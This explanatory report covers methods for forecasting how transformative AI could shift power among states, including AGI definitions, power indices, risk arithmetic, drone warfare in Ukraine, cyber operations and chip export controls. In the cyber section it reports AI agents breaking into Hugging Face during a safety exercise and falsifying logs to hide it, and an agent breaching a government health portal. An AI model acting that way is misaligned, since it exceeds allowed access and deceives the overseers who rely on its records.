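# Forecasting the long-term international effects of transformative AI from evidence about current systems

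## What is being forecast, and from what evidence

Forecasting the long-term international effects of artificial intelligence (AI) means estimating how AI much more capable than today's would change power, war and cooperation among states. Political scientists, economists, defence analysts and AI researchers all make these forecasts. AI that capable does not exist yet, so they have to reason from current systems, such as programs that write software, translate, identify vehicles in drone video or hold a conversation.

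One question a forecaster might ask is whether a single state will produce more than half of world output in 2045. No state produces close to that share today. For one to get there, AI would have to become far more capable than it is, one country would have to turn that capability into production much faster than the others, and the others would have to fail to copy it, buy it or stop it. Forecasting each of these conditions requires quite different evidence, and a forecaster can be right about one and badly wrong about another.

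### Transformative AI and AGI

*Transformative AI* means AI whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution. One very general program could qualify, and so could a thousand specialised ones. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, a research agenda that set out much of the field's vocabulary, used a lower threshold, which was AI that could bring radical changes in welfare, wealth or power. He wanted researchers to stay alert to small beginnings, because the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an expert survey, defined it as AI that replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, applied the phrase to AI that can go beyond a single task but falls short of superintelligence,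 meaning AI far better than people at everything that matters. By that definition, the chatbots of 2023 already qualified. A probability for "transformative AI by 2040" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that matches human performance across most intellectual tasks. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the company DeepMind, coined it again independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote. Definitions have multiplied since. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper scores AI on the kinds of tests psychologists give people, and puts GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at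 27 per cent. *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, written by Mitre and Predd for the American research organisation RAND, defines it as human-level or superhuman cognition across a wide variety of tasks.

A system that proves theorems better than nearly any mathematician but forgets by Friday what a colleague told it on Monday might pass under RAND's wording. It would fail under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which compares AI with a well-educated adult, who would remember. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, reports much the same result for the systems that researchers tested in 2024 and 2025. They were highly proficient in knowledge-heavy domains, but their severe deficits in long-term memory meant they were not AGI by the psychological standard.

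AI could be transformative without being AGI. Dafoe thought that many transformative systems might arrive long before any machine had a child's ability to carry a lesson from one task to another. An AGI that nobody could afford to run, however, would transform very little. *Capability* is what a system can do under stated conditions, and *diffusion* is the spread of a technology's use through an economy, an armed force or the world. Diffusion can lag behind capability for a long time in the case of a *general-purpose technology*, one that, like electricity, improves for decades and finds uses in most sectors. The evidence for these forecasts comes from *current systems*, meaning AI that people were using or testing by late 2026, whether engineers built it for one task or for many.

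### The vocabulary of power and war

The *balance of power* is the distribution of economic and military strength among states. Technology can shift it on the battlefield or through the economy. According to Horowitz, military superiority depends on the economy over the medium to long term.

*Deterrence* means discouraging an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it gains. Between nuclear powers, it depends on *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. Missile submarines provide much of this capability because an enemy cannot find them all. AI that could track them from sensor data would weaken second-strike capability and might make striking first look attractive in a crisis. Dafoe lists the security of nuclear retaliation first among the strategic conditions that AI could alter.

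The *offence-defence balance* is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending. Dafoe says a technology favours defence if, for a given goal, attacking costs relatively more than defending. Who owns the technology can matter as much as what it does. Horowitz gives the example of the machine gun, which helped the attacker when only one side had it. When both sides had it, along with barbed wire, it helped produce the trench stalemate of the First World War.

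A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had world domination in mind. It requires far more than economic dominance. A state could produce well over half of world output and still lack it if a poorer rival could still retaliate after a nuclear first strike.

### What "narrow" used to mean

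Much of the writing on AI and international politics dates from around 2018 and concerns "narrow" AI. The meaning of "narrow" has since changed, and readers who miss this will misjudge the basis for the older work's conclusions.

Narrow AI then meant a system for one job. A 2016 United States government report, summarised in Robotics Law Journal's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), gave strategic games, translation, self-driving vehicles and image recognition as examples. Horowitz's examples were AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and the image recognition in Project Maven, an American military programme to automate the analysis of drone video. He wrote that systems like AlphaGo had "no prospect of doing anything beyond that task". Dafoe observed that systems vastly better than people at some tasks were incompetent at simple neighbouring ones. He mentioned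 Winograd schemas, short puzzles that can only be solved by using common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to.

The general-purpose models of 2026 do many jobs, so the old sense of "narrow" no longer fits them. But they do those jobs unevenly. Burnell and colleagues call their capabilities "jagged" and propose comparing each system with a sample of adults on ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, to show the gaps. Anyone who still calls such a system narrow has to mean that it is reliable in only part of what people do.

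A forecaster might want to know whether AI will be able to write software. If she learned in 2018 that AlphaGo had beaten the best human Go players, she could infer something about its training method, which engineers could apply afresh to other problems, but nothing about whether AlphaGo itself could program. If she learned in 2026 that a general-purpose model had done well on a mathematics test, she would have some evidence that it could also program. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives an idea of how strong that evidence is.

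Krakauer collected the scores of 39 models, released between 2019 and 2025, on 14 benchmarks. Nineteen of the models had scores on all five of a core set covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. On this core set, a single underlying factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation among models (4.50 out of a total variance of 5, since each standardised test contributes 1). If the tests were unrelated, each factor would account for about 20 per cent. With few exceptions, models that were good at the mathematics were also good at the programming.

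Krakauer notes that part of that 90 per cent comes from models' general improvement over time, which makes almost any two tests correlate across the years, and from laboratories tuning their models to well-known benchmarks. He also finds signs that the correlation is weakening. On four of the tests, one factor explained 92 per cent of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64 per cent among four models from the period beginning in September 2024, when developers turned to models that reason at length before answering. Four models are too few to settle the question, since even random scores would produce a large first factor in so small a sample, but the drop is consistent with the jagged profiles that other researchers describe. In his data, scores on programming and on a harder test of general knowledge were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.04.

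A forecaster in 2026 can therefore infer more than her predecessor could, though less than an impressive demonstration might suggest. The change matters for forecasting world output because general-purpose models provide evidence about a wide range of office and laboratory work at once, whereas single-task systems supported guesses about one industry at a time. The evidence still has large gaps where the models are weak.

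### Three inferences

Forecasting AI's international effects requires inferring what future systems will be able to do from what today's can do, how those capabilities will change national power, and how states will act as a result. Authors often spell out only the inference that interests them and leave the others implicit.

Forecasters usually predict future systems by extending a measured trend, such as the growth in time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. This method fails when the next systems differ in kind from those in the trend. In 2018, Horowitz wrote about narrow applications of AI because they seemed the most likely to affect armed forces over the following two decades. He cited surveys in which only half of AI researchers expected a machine to be capable of writing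 a best-selling book by 2049. This was a careful reading of the evidence he had, but five years later GPT-4 was solving problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. The assumption that AI would reach the military one task at a time no longer held, with fifteen years of the forecast period left.

Even if an extrapolation correctly predicts when an AI capability will arrive, organisations still have to work out how to use it. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but according to Horowitz, it saw carriers as a source of spotter planes for its battleships because it was the best in the world at fighting with battleships. The Japanese and American navies used carriers as mobile airfields and changed naval warfare. An analyst in 1918 who predicted future sea power from who invented the carrier would have picked the wrong country. Using today's AI rankings to forecast shares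 of world output in 2045 carries the same risk.

The last inference, from the balance of power to how governments respond, can fail even when everything before it is correct. Dafoe's account of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, suggests that governments do not always respond to the balance of power as it is. American intelligence knew well how far the Soviet programme had come. President Eisenhower's administration did not want a space race and tried to persuade the public that the satellite mattered little. Within months, public alarm had reversed American technology policy and led to the creation of ARPA, the military research agency now called DARPA. A forecaster with perfect knowledge of Soviet rocketry and of the president's wishes would have predicted the wrong policy. This is one case, from a democracy with a free press, and it does not show that publics usually get their way.

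The uncertainty compounds with each step. Someone who is 70 per cent confident of each step, given that the earlier steps hold, should be about 34 per cent confident of all three.

### Who makes these forecasts, and what they expect

The field is young. In 2016 a White House report held that general AI was decades away and that long-term concerns about it "should have little impact on current policy", according to Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016). By 2018 several groups were working on the subject. Dafoe's agenda came from a centre at Oxford that then had almost a dozen people, as he said in 80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*. The same summer, Chatham House in London published Cummings, Roff and colleagues (2018), *Artificial Intelligence and International Affairs*, and the Center for a New American Security in Washington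 compared AI with the technologies of past industrial revolutions. A syllabus by Zwetsloot (2018) for people entering the field began with readings on short- to medium-term security, the subject of most of the literature at the time. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) still called the long-term effects under-explored, and found little analysis of the long-run consequences of the many ways AI could concentrate power.

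RAND began its work on the geopolitics of AGI in December 2023. Mitre and Predd acknowledge that timelines, technical paradigms and implications are all uncertain, but they argue for doing the work anyway, because a government that assumes AGI won't arrive will have no ideas ready if it does. The work now continues in a permanent *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* at RAND, which brings technologists together with strategists and economists and has run hundreds of simulations. RAND's guiding question was how the United States government should respond. This is narrower than asking what will happen to the world, so the research is likely to be most extensive on matters the US government has to decide. AI companies also employ some of the people who shape the debate. Dafoe, for example, is now at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the framework by Burnell and colleagues.

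People who accept the same definitions still disagree about what to expect. Some think AI capability will matter more than anything else. They reason that if AI can do AI research, the leader can use its systems to build better ones and widen its lead, so adoption habits and diplomacy will hardly matter. Segal takes this possibility seriously in *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, writing that superintelligence would transform geopolitics but is "not a given". On this view, the most important evidence is about inputs such as computing power. In May 2025, the United States had roughly 75 per cent of the world's AI chip cluster performance and China had 15 per cent.

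Others expect AI to spread as earlier technologies did. A 2018 report from CNAS, a Washington institute, likened it to electricity or the combustion engine. Dafoe, in a later essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, called the comparison with steam and electricity broadly mainstream. People who hold this view look at who uses AI well. Segal finds the same hope among middle powers such as India, Japan and the Gulf states, which are betting that diffusion will matter at least as much as invention. The two camps disagree largely about whether AI can speed up its own development enough to outpace its slow adoption, and nobody has yet made observations at the scale needed to settle this.

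A third group makes a serious case for doubting that anyone can make such forecasts. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) cites cyberwarfare and drones, whose effects analysts struggled to anticipate and sometimes could not assess accurately even after armies had deployed them. If experts cannot agree on what effects drones have already had, a claim about AI's effects in 2045 deserves little deference. But governments still have to make decisions, even if they decline to forecast. The 2016 advice to leave general AI out of current policy rested on a forecast that it was decades away, and ministries that change nothing today are relying on a similar assumption. The sceptics have a stronger case when they ask for questions worded so that people can later check whether the forecaster was wrong.

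## Turning the question into one that can be checked

The question "How will AI change world order?" is too vague for any answer to be proved wrong. Someone who said in 2026 that AI would reshape the balance of power could claim success in 2045 if one country dominated the world, if none did, or if a few countries had swapped places in the economic rankings. To make the question checkable, a forecaster has to choose an outcome, a way to measure it, a date, and a source for settling disputes.

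Forecasters have often left out at least one of these. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, looked for old long-range forecasts that it could mark right or wrong. One from 1964 expected "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Another 1964 forecast expected a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which the internet made this true depends on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions. There is much less room to dispute whether a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 was right.

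Even a precisely worded forecast can't be checked if nobody collects the numbers. A 1967 forecast predicted that about 232 million Americans would be 14 or older in 2000. Researchers working for Open Philanthropy found two sources to check it against, but they disagreed substantially, and one counted only people 15 or older. It therefore helps to name the source in advance, along with a substitute in case the first one stops publishing.

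The *clairvoyance test* is a good check on a question's wording. A question passes if someone who could see the whole future, but couldn't read the forecaster's mind, could answer it without asking what it means. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 25 years. "Will India become a nuclear power?" would have failed the test in 1988, because India had set off a nuclear device in 1974 but had never declared itself a nuclear-weapon state. The experts instead estimated how likely each country was to declare officially that it had nuclear weapons, with at least one verifiable test explosion to back the declaration. A secession counted only if at least one other state recognised it. Even so, people could dispute whether the border between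 China and India had changed by 2022.

### Measures of national power

"Will China overtake the United States?" also fails the test, because the clairvoyant would have to ask "in what?" If the answer is gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what is produced within a country in a year, she would still need to know how to convert yuan into dollars. Statistics Times' *Projected world GDP ranking* (2026) puts the United States $11.2 trillion ahead of China in 2026 at market exchange rates, but puts China $11.7 trillion ahead at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for China's lower prices for things like rent and haircuts.

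Market exchange rates suit questions about international power better, because countries pay foreign suppliers of chips, oil and weapons at those rates. The drawback is that a country's share of world output can jump when its currency does, even if its production hasn't changed. Based on the International Monetary Fund (IMF) figures in Коваленко's *World's largest economies in 2026 ranked by GDP*, the American share at market rates in 2026 is about 26 per cent and the Chinese share about 17 per cent.

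A country's share of world output would still be a useful measure if machines did most of the work, because it counts production regardless of who or what does it. But it values production at the price paid. If AI pushed the price of legal advice, design and software close to zero, supplying most of the world's demand for them might add little to a country's GDP.

Scholars of war more often use the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), from Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, a dataset that covers 1816 to 2022. A state's CINC score for a given year is the average of its shares of the world's population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. According to *cow_nmc*, a help page for the statistics package peacesciencer, the United States had the highest score on record in 1945, after the war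 had wrecked most of the other great powers.

Half of this index is a count of people. A state that had replaced most of its workers and soldiers with machines might have 4 per cent of the world's population, city-dwellers and soldiers, and 5 per cent of its steel, but account for 40 per cent of its energy use and 60 per cent of its military spending. Its score would be just under 0.20, and would fall further each time the army replaced soldiers with drones. Even with all the world's steel, energy use and military spending, the state would score only 0.52. Energy use is the component most likely to reflect an AI build-out directly, because data centres consume so much energy.

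Beckley argues in *The Power of Nations* that gross figures such as population and GDP mislead, and that analysts should instead measure net resources, a country's assets minus its liabilities. China looks weaker on this measure, since a government has to feed, police and care for a large population before it can spend anything abroad. Subtracting liabilities might matter even more if AI replaced labour, because people who no longer worked would still need an income. However, Beckley estimates net resources by multiplying GDP by GDP per head, and this shortcut would be badly wrong for automated economies. If two states had identical automated economies, but one had 10 million people and the other 300 million, the smaller state would score thirty times higher. It would have fewer people to support, but that is unlikely to make it thirty times as powerful.

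All three measures assume to some extent that people do the producing and the fighting. Share of world output depends on that assumption least.

### Slow variables and accumulating risk

An expert has little hope of predicting who will be the American president in 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues therefore chose "slow-motion variables", which change rarely enough to give long-range forecasters a chance, but often enough that "nothing will happen" isn't always right. They compare the task to that of structural engineers, who can't say when a house will slide down a hill but can say how the risk depends on the slope and soil. A variable qualified if it changed in 5 to 25 per cent of cases over 25 years. Among the countries on their lists, nuclear status changed in about 12 per cent of cases and borders in about 23 per cent. They also mention national GDP rankings as a slow-motion variable.

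A country's share of world output usually changes slowly because it depends on things that take decades to build, such as factories, cities and an educated workforce. Two economies that grow at the same rate also keep the same relative size, however fast they grow. Forecasting the effects of AI partly means asking whether shares will keep changing slowly. Their past stability is a sensible starting point, but it is weak evidence about a world in which a country could manufacture its own workforce, because it comes from a world where people did the work.

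A correct answer is also hard to score, because no state produces close to half of world output today. Someone who had never heard of AI would say "no" for 2045 and would quite possibly be right. Tetlock and colleagues compared their experts with a simple rule that always predicted no change, and such a comparison shows how much credit a correct answer deserves. Asking about shares in 2030, 2035 and 2040 as well would help separate forecasters who understood what was happening from those who were lucky.

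Sudden events, such as the use of a nuclear weapon, need some arithmetic of their own. Suppose that the chance of the event in any one year is f. The chance of getting through a year without it is 1 − f. If f stays the same and each year is independent of the others, the chance of getting through T years is (1 − f)^T, so the chance of at least one such event is:

1 − (1 − f)^T

Tetlock and colleagues use the example of a 1 per cent annual risk of nuclear war, which they chose for the arithmetic, not as an estimate. The risk over a century is then 1 − 0.99^100, or 63.4 per cent.

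People commonly make one of two mistakes when converting a 1 per cent yearly risk into a risk over a century. Some add up the yearly risks and get 100 per cent, which counts a century with two wars twice. At 2 per cent a year, adding would give an impossible 200 per cent. Others average the yearly risks and get 1 per cent, as if a hundred years were no more dangerous than one. Adding causes only a small error over short periods. For the 19 years from 2027 to 2045, a 1 per cent annual risk comes to 17.4 per cent by the formula, 19 per cent by adding and 1 per cent by averaging.

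A constant f fits AI poorly, because AI might make the 2040s much more dangerous than the 2020s. A forecaster can instead give each year its own risk, multiply the chances of getting through each year, and subtract the result from 1. If the annual risk were 1 per cent for ten years and 5 per cent for the next nine, the total risk would be 1 − 0.99^10 × 0.95^9, or 43 per cent. The assumption that the years are independent is also doubtful, since a crisis in one year can make the next more dangerous.

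### Forecasting technology and politics separately

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, scored predictions from the 1990s about the weapons of 2020. They argue that technology and politics "deserve to be forecasted separately". They counted a predicted weapon as having arrived if it had reached level 8 on the American defence department's scale of technology readiness. At that level, engineers have built an actual system and shown in tests that it works. Level 9 requires success in real operations, so reaching it depends partly on whether there has been a war. Widespread use would also have been a poor test, because armies often don't field a new weapon until they need it, which depends on the threats they face.

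A forecast that AI will make missile submarines vulnerable by 2040 could fail because the sensors don't work, because no navy buys enough of them, or because submarine commanders learn to hide better. A single probability for the whole claim combines the opinions of physicists, finance ministries and sailors, so if it turns out wrong, nobody learns whose judgment was mistaken.

Kott and Perconti's assessors still struggled with vague wording. One forecast was that a "combat air platform" would use tilt-rotors, propellers that swivel so that an aircraft can take off like a helicopter and fly like an aeroplane. Six of the seven assessors who scored it gave it half marks, and the other gave it none. By then the US Marines had been flying a tilt-rotor troop transport for over a decade, but a clairvoyant would have to ask whether a transport counts as a combat platform. Some forecasters had in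 mind a component, others a finished system, and others the job the system would do for its user. Discussions of AI often confuse the same three things, for example a high score on an accountancy exam, a product that keeps a firm's books, and a firm that needs no accountants.

Technical forecasts are harder to separate from political ones for AI than for a tank shell, because export controls on chips and government funding both affect how quickly AI improves. Conditional forecasts partly solve this problem. A forecaster can estimate when a capability will arrive and, separately, what states will do if it does.

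### The running question

The rest of this report tries out each method on the question of whether a single state will produce more than half of world output, at market exchange rates, in 2045.

The choice of half comes from Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a tentative essay on whether a leader in AI could come to dominate economically without conquering anyone. It considers a world in which AI can do both mental and physical work, so that output buys more labour, which produces more output, and larger economies grow faster. A country with a quarter of world output could not outgrow the rest, because the other countries could trade among themselves and form a larger economy. A country with more than half could refuse to trade and still grow faster than the rest combined. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect growth to accelerate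 like this. If they are right, half is a very large share but has no special significance.

The wording needs a few more details to pass the clairvoyance test. A source like the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) could settle the question, but a forecaster should name an edition because the figures are revised. The October 2025 edition put world output in 2026 at $123.6 trillion and the April 2026 edition put it at $126.3 trillion, a difference of 2 per cent, which could decide a close case. The April 2047 edition would do, with the World Bank's figures as a substitute. A state's output is whatever the IMF lists under its name in that edition, so the clairvoyant needn't ask whether China includes Taiwan. The question is only about output in 2045, so a state that passed half of world output in 2041 and fell back below it by 2044 would not count.

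For the answer to be yes by way of AI, three things have to happen:

1. AI able to do most remote work exists by 2035.
2. Given that, one state outgrows the rest by enough to be on course for more than half of world output in 2045.
3. Given both, no rival response closes the gap.

Remote work here means work that people can do on a computer from anywhere. "Most" can mean the work that took up over half of the hours people spent on remote work in 2025. AI would have to do that work competently and for no more than a person would cost. As in Kott and Perconti, the AI only has to exist and function, even if few firms use it yet. A panel would have to judge whether AI met this standard, and Open Philanthropy warns that using a panel can be prohibitively expensive.

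Whether one state can outgrow the rest depends largely on how fast the others catch up. RAND asks when an early lead in AGI turns into durable economic dominance. The running question requires less, since a lead that lasted through 2045 but was gone by 2060 would count. Forethought guesses that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

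Forethought sets aside the possibility that other countries would intervene by force, but rival governments might pool their markets, sabotage data centres or go to war. Some acts, such as a state-funded campaign to steal the leader's designs, are hard to assign to either the second or the third condition. The simplest rule is to go by timing, so that anything rivals do before the leader is on course counts under the second condition and anything later counts under the third.

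Multiplying the three probabilities, each conditional on the earlier conditions holding, gives roughly the probability of a yes. The leader could still fall short for reasons unrelated to its rivals, such as a civil war. A state could also pass half in other ways, if suitable AI arrived in 2037 and spread very quickly, or if a war ruined all the other states. A forecaster has to lower the estimate for the first possibility and raise it for the others.

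### What the question leaves out

The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output, so an alliance could dominate the world economy even if the answer to a question about a single country remained no. According to a Forethought essay, such a bloc is more likely than any single country to outgrow the rest of the world. The essay describes a single company doing so as less likely but "strikingly plausible".

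GDP also measures production by where it takes place, so it is a poor guide to who profits. In one of Forethought's scenarios, American AI directs German workers in German factories. The fees that the Germans pay for the AI count towards American output, but the value added by the factories counts towards German output, even if American investors own the factories.

The question also doesn't cover war, cooperation or the security of nuclear weapons. If AI made every economy ten times larger at the same pace, their shares would stay the same and the answer would be no, even though the world had changed enormously. These outcomes need separate questions. Tetlock and colleagues provide a good model. In 1997, they asked experts how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 or 100 years. They specified that the weapon had to be aimed at a military or civilian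 target, so a warning shot would not count.

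## What current systems have shown about relations between states

By November 2026, AI was steering drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine, and the American and Chinese presidents had discussed AI in person. Evidence about its effects on relations between states is plentiful, but much of it comes from people with a stake in the conclusions, such as arms makers, army officers and ministers. A forecaster needs to know who produced a number, and how, before using it to infer anything about 2045.

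### Drones in Ukraine

Ukrainian soldiers fly small explosive drones by watching video from an onboard camera. Russian jamming often cuts the radio link just before the drone arrives, and the drone misses. If the drone has an AI guidance module, a small computer with a camera, the pilot finds a target and locks on to it, and the module steers the drone the rest of the way without the link. One Ukrainian company's module costs about $50 to $100.

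*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report from the Washington research institute CSIS, found that such guidance raised the share of successful strikes from about 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The gain would be smaller for highly skilled pilots, who already succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time. Their success rate would rise by a factor of between 1.4 and 2.7, compared with at least 3.5 for an average crew.

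CSIS also found that one or two drones can now do a job that used to take eight or nine. This largely restates the rise in the success rate from 12 to 75 per cent, so it adds little independent confirmation. If each drone succeeds with probability p, one success takes an average of 1/p drones, which is 8.3 at 12 per cent and 1.3 at 75 per cent.

The figures come from interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, some of whom sell the modules. A strike counts as a success if it lands within a reasonable radius of the target, so a tank counted as hit may still be repairable. Crews may also save the modules for the missions that suit them best. A fair test would require giving modules at random to crews facing the same targets and jamming, but an army at war has little reason to run one.

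Even an accurate figure might not last. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a field study for the French institute Ifri, reports that Russian jamming cut the accuracy of Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell, from 70 per cent to 6 per cent at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive. This number also comes from an interview. In 2024 Ukraine and Russia also began using a low-tech answer to jamming, drones that trail a fibre-optic cable and so have no radio link to jam. The value of AI guidance is therefore its advantage over cable-controlled drones, which is smaller than its advantage over drones with an unprotected radio link.

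The evidence that use of AI-guided drones has grown is stronger than the evidence on their hit rates. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator to pick out targets. According to Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, AI guidance spread widely among short-range drones in 2025 and among mid-range ones in 2026. By September 2026, a defence source had told Janes (2026), a military publisher, that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months. The Hornet is an American-made attack drone with a range of over 200 kilometres, and most of the strikes relied on AI guidance. The figure comes from a single unnamed source and counts drones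 used, not targets destroyed. Still, Ukraine seems to have gone from a trial purchase of AI-enhanced drones in 2024 to routine use in about two years.

AI also helps to shoot drones down. Varenikova (2026) reported in the *New York Times* that Ukrainian interceptors made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type attack drones between November 2025 and June 2026. These strikes are very few compared with the hundreds of drones Russia can launch in a night.

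It is harder to establish how much people still control. In December 2024 Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, but people drove every machine by remote control. Kostiuk and colleagues concluded in early 2026 that AI in Ukraine mostly speeds up analysis, while people keep the decision to kill. In some cases it cut the time a commander needs to choose a target from days to minutes. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers without any human oversight in a test near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. If the report is true, the army had already tried something that researchers still described as absent from the battlefield a year later, perhaps because interviews are a poor way to find out about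 practices that an army would rather not discuss.

None of this shows whether AI has changed the course of the war. Both sides use drones and both adapt, so an improvement by one may only cancel an improvement by the other. There is even less evidence from other wars. Segal mentions that American forces used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, to support operations in Iran, but that does not show the model made a difference.

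### Cyber operations

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. These tests measure capability well because the testers know exactly what the model did. They can't show whether a government would order a similar attack on a rival, or how an alert defender would react.

In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. These incidents were real rather than simulated, but they are weak evidence of how states use AI against each other, since no state is known to have ordered them. They do show that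 a government could find a foreign company's software inside its systems and have to work out, perhaps quickly, whether a rival had sent it.

Claims about deliberate attacks by states are harder to check. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that "dangerous" Chinese models are being used in cyberattacks, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He made the claim while arguing that American laboratories had to keep their lead. Even a disinterested official would struggle to measure how often this happens because, according to a commentary listed in CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), the US government has no systematic way to tell whether an attack relied on new AI capabilities or on conventional methods.

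The incidents on record are a skewed sample, because an attack is included only if the victim notices it, someone traces it to AI, and that person is willing to publish. A rise in reported AI attacks could mean more attacks or better detection. Forecasters can track trends better through repeated tests on the same cyber range, and treat incidents as evidence of what is possible.

### Adoption by governments and firms

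Ukraine also shows how quickly a government can adopt AI when it has to. Its ministries of defence, economy and education have all used software from Palantir, an American data company that provided its services free of charge. More than 1,500 officials have used face recognition from another American company, Clearview AI, and have identified over 230,000 Russians with it. Kostiuk and colleagues note that Ukraine presents itself as a laboratory where companies can prove their products in war, which gives both the companies and the government a reason to advertise successes. Few other governments have as strong a motive to adopt AI or as many suppliers eager to help, so Ukraine has probably adopted it about as fast as a state can.

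The US government also adopted AI largely by buying or borrowing it from private firms, as other governments do. Segal compares $109 billion of American private investment in AI in 2024 with the roughly $3.3 billion that Washington put into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. The ratio of 33 to 1 exaggerates the gap, because it leaves out military research and compares investment of all kinds with research alone. But governments clearly depend on companies they don't control. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk while American forces were still using its model.

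Much of the evidence on AI adoption by country measures the wrong thing for a forecast of output. Segal reports that in 2024 the United States had 40 notable AI models, China 15 and Europe three, but a country that builds no models can still use those built elsewhere. One CNAS researcher describes the Chinese government as strongly promoting diffusion, and another describes Chinese models as increasingly popular around the world, but these descriptions don't measure the rate of use. Surveys that ask firms whether they use AI are not much better, because they count a firm where one clerk drafts emails with a chatbot the same as a firm that has automated its accounts department. Answering the running question about shares of world output requires data on the extent of adoption within firms, measured in hours of work or in output per worker.

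### Chips, copying and China's lag

The clearest sign of inequality between states is the American lead in computing power, about five to one over China by Segal's figures for May 2025. But the share of chips located in a country can differ from the share it uses. For example, a Chinese company that rents chips in a Malaysian data centre adds to China's AI capability.

Washington tried to stop this in November 2026 with a rule on remote access to advanced chips. The rule was announced by BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, and took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to supply covered chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold equals roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard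 USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. Leading companies train models on clusters many times that size. The rule can also apply to chips already abroad. The operator of a foreign data centre needs American permission to start renting them to a restricted customer on that scale, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

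The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned customers (law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Washington cited the risk that companies there would divert the chips. The rule is evidence that American officials thought chips were getting past the earlier controls, but nobody has had time to measure whether the new ones work. Their legal basis may also be uncertain, because BIS used to advise that its regulations didn't cover the sale of computing power as a service (law firm WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). WilmerHale also sees signs of a split in the government, since BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule.

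Export controls are meant to widen the lag between American and Chinese models. People usually measure this lag in months. If a leading model reaches some score in January and a rival first matches it in August, the rival is seven months behind on that test. But a follower can match a leader partly by copying it. CNAS researchers describe Chinese developers gaining unauthorised access to American models and extracting their capabilities, which is known as adversarial distillation. A company that relies on this might stay seven months behind for years, seeming about to overtake the leader but unable to take the lead. If the leader kept its best models private, the lag could grow suddenly.

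Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make copying easier still. The leading American laboratories mostly keep their models closed, while Chinese companies have released increasingly capable open ones. No government can recall a model that people have downloaded. A state that can't train a leading model may therefore be able to run one that is only somewhat worse, as long as somebody else keeps publishing open models.

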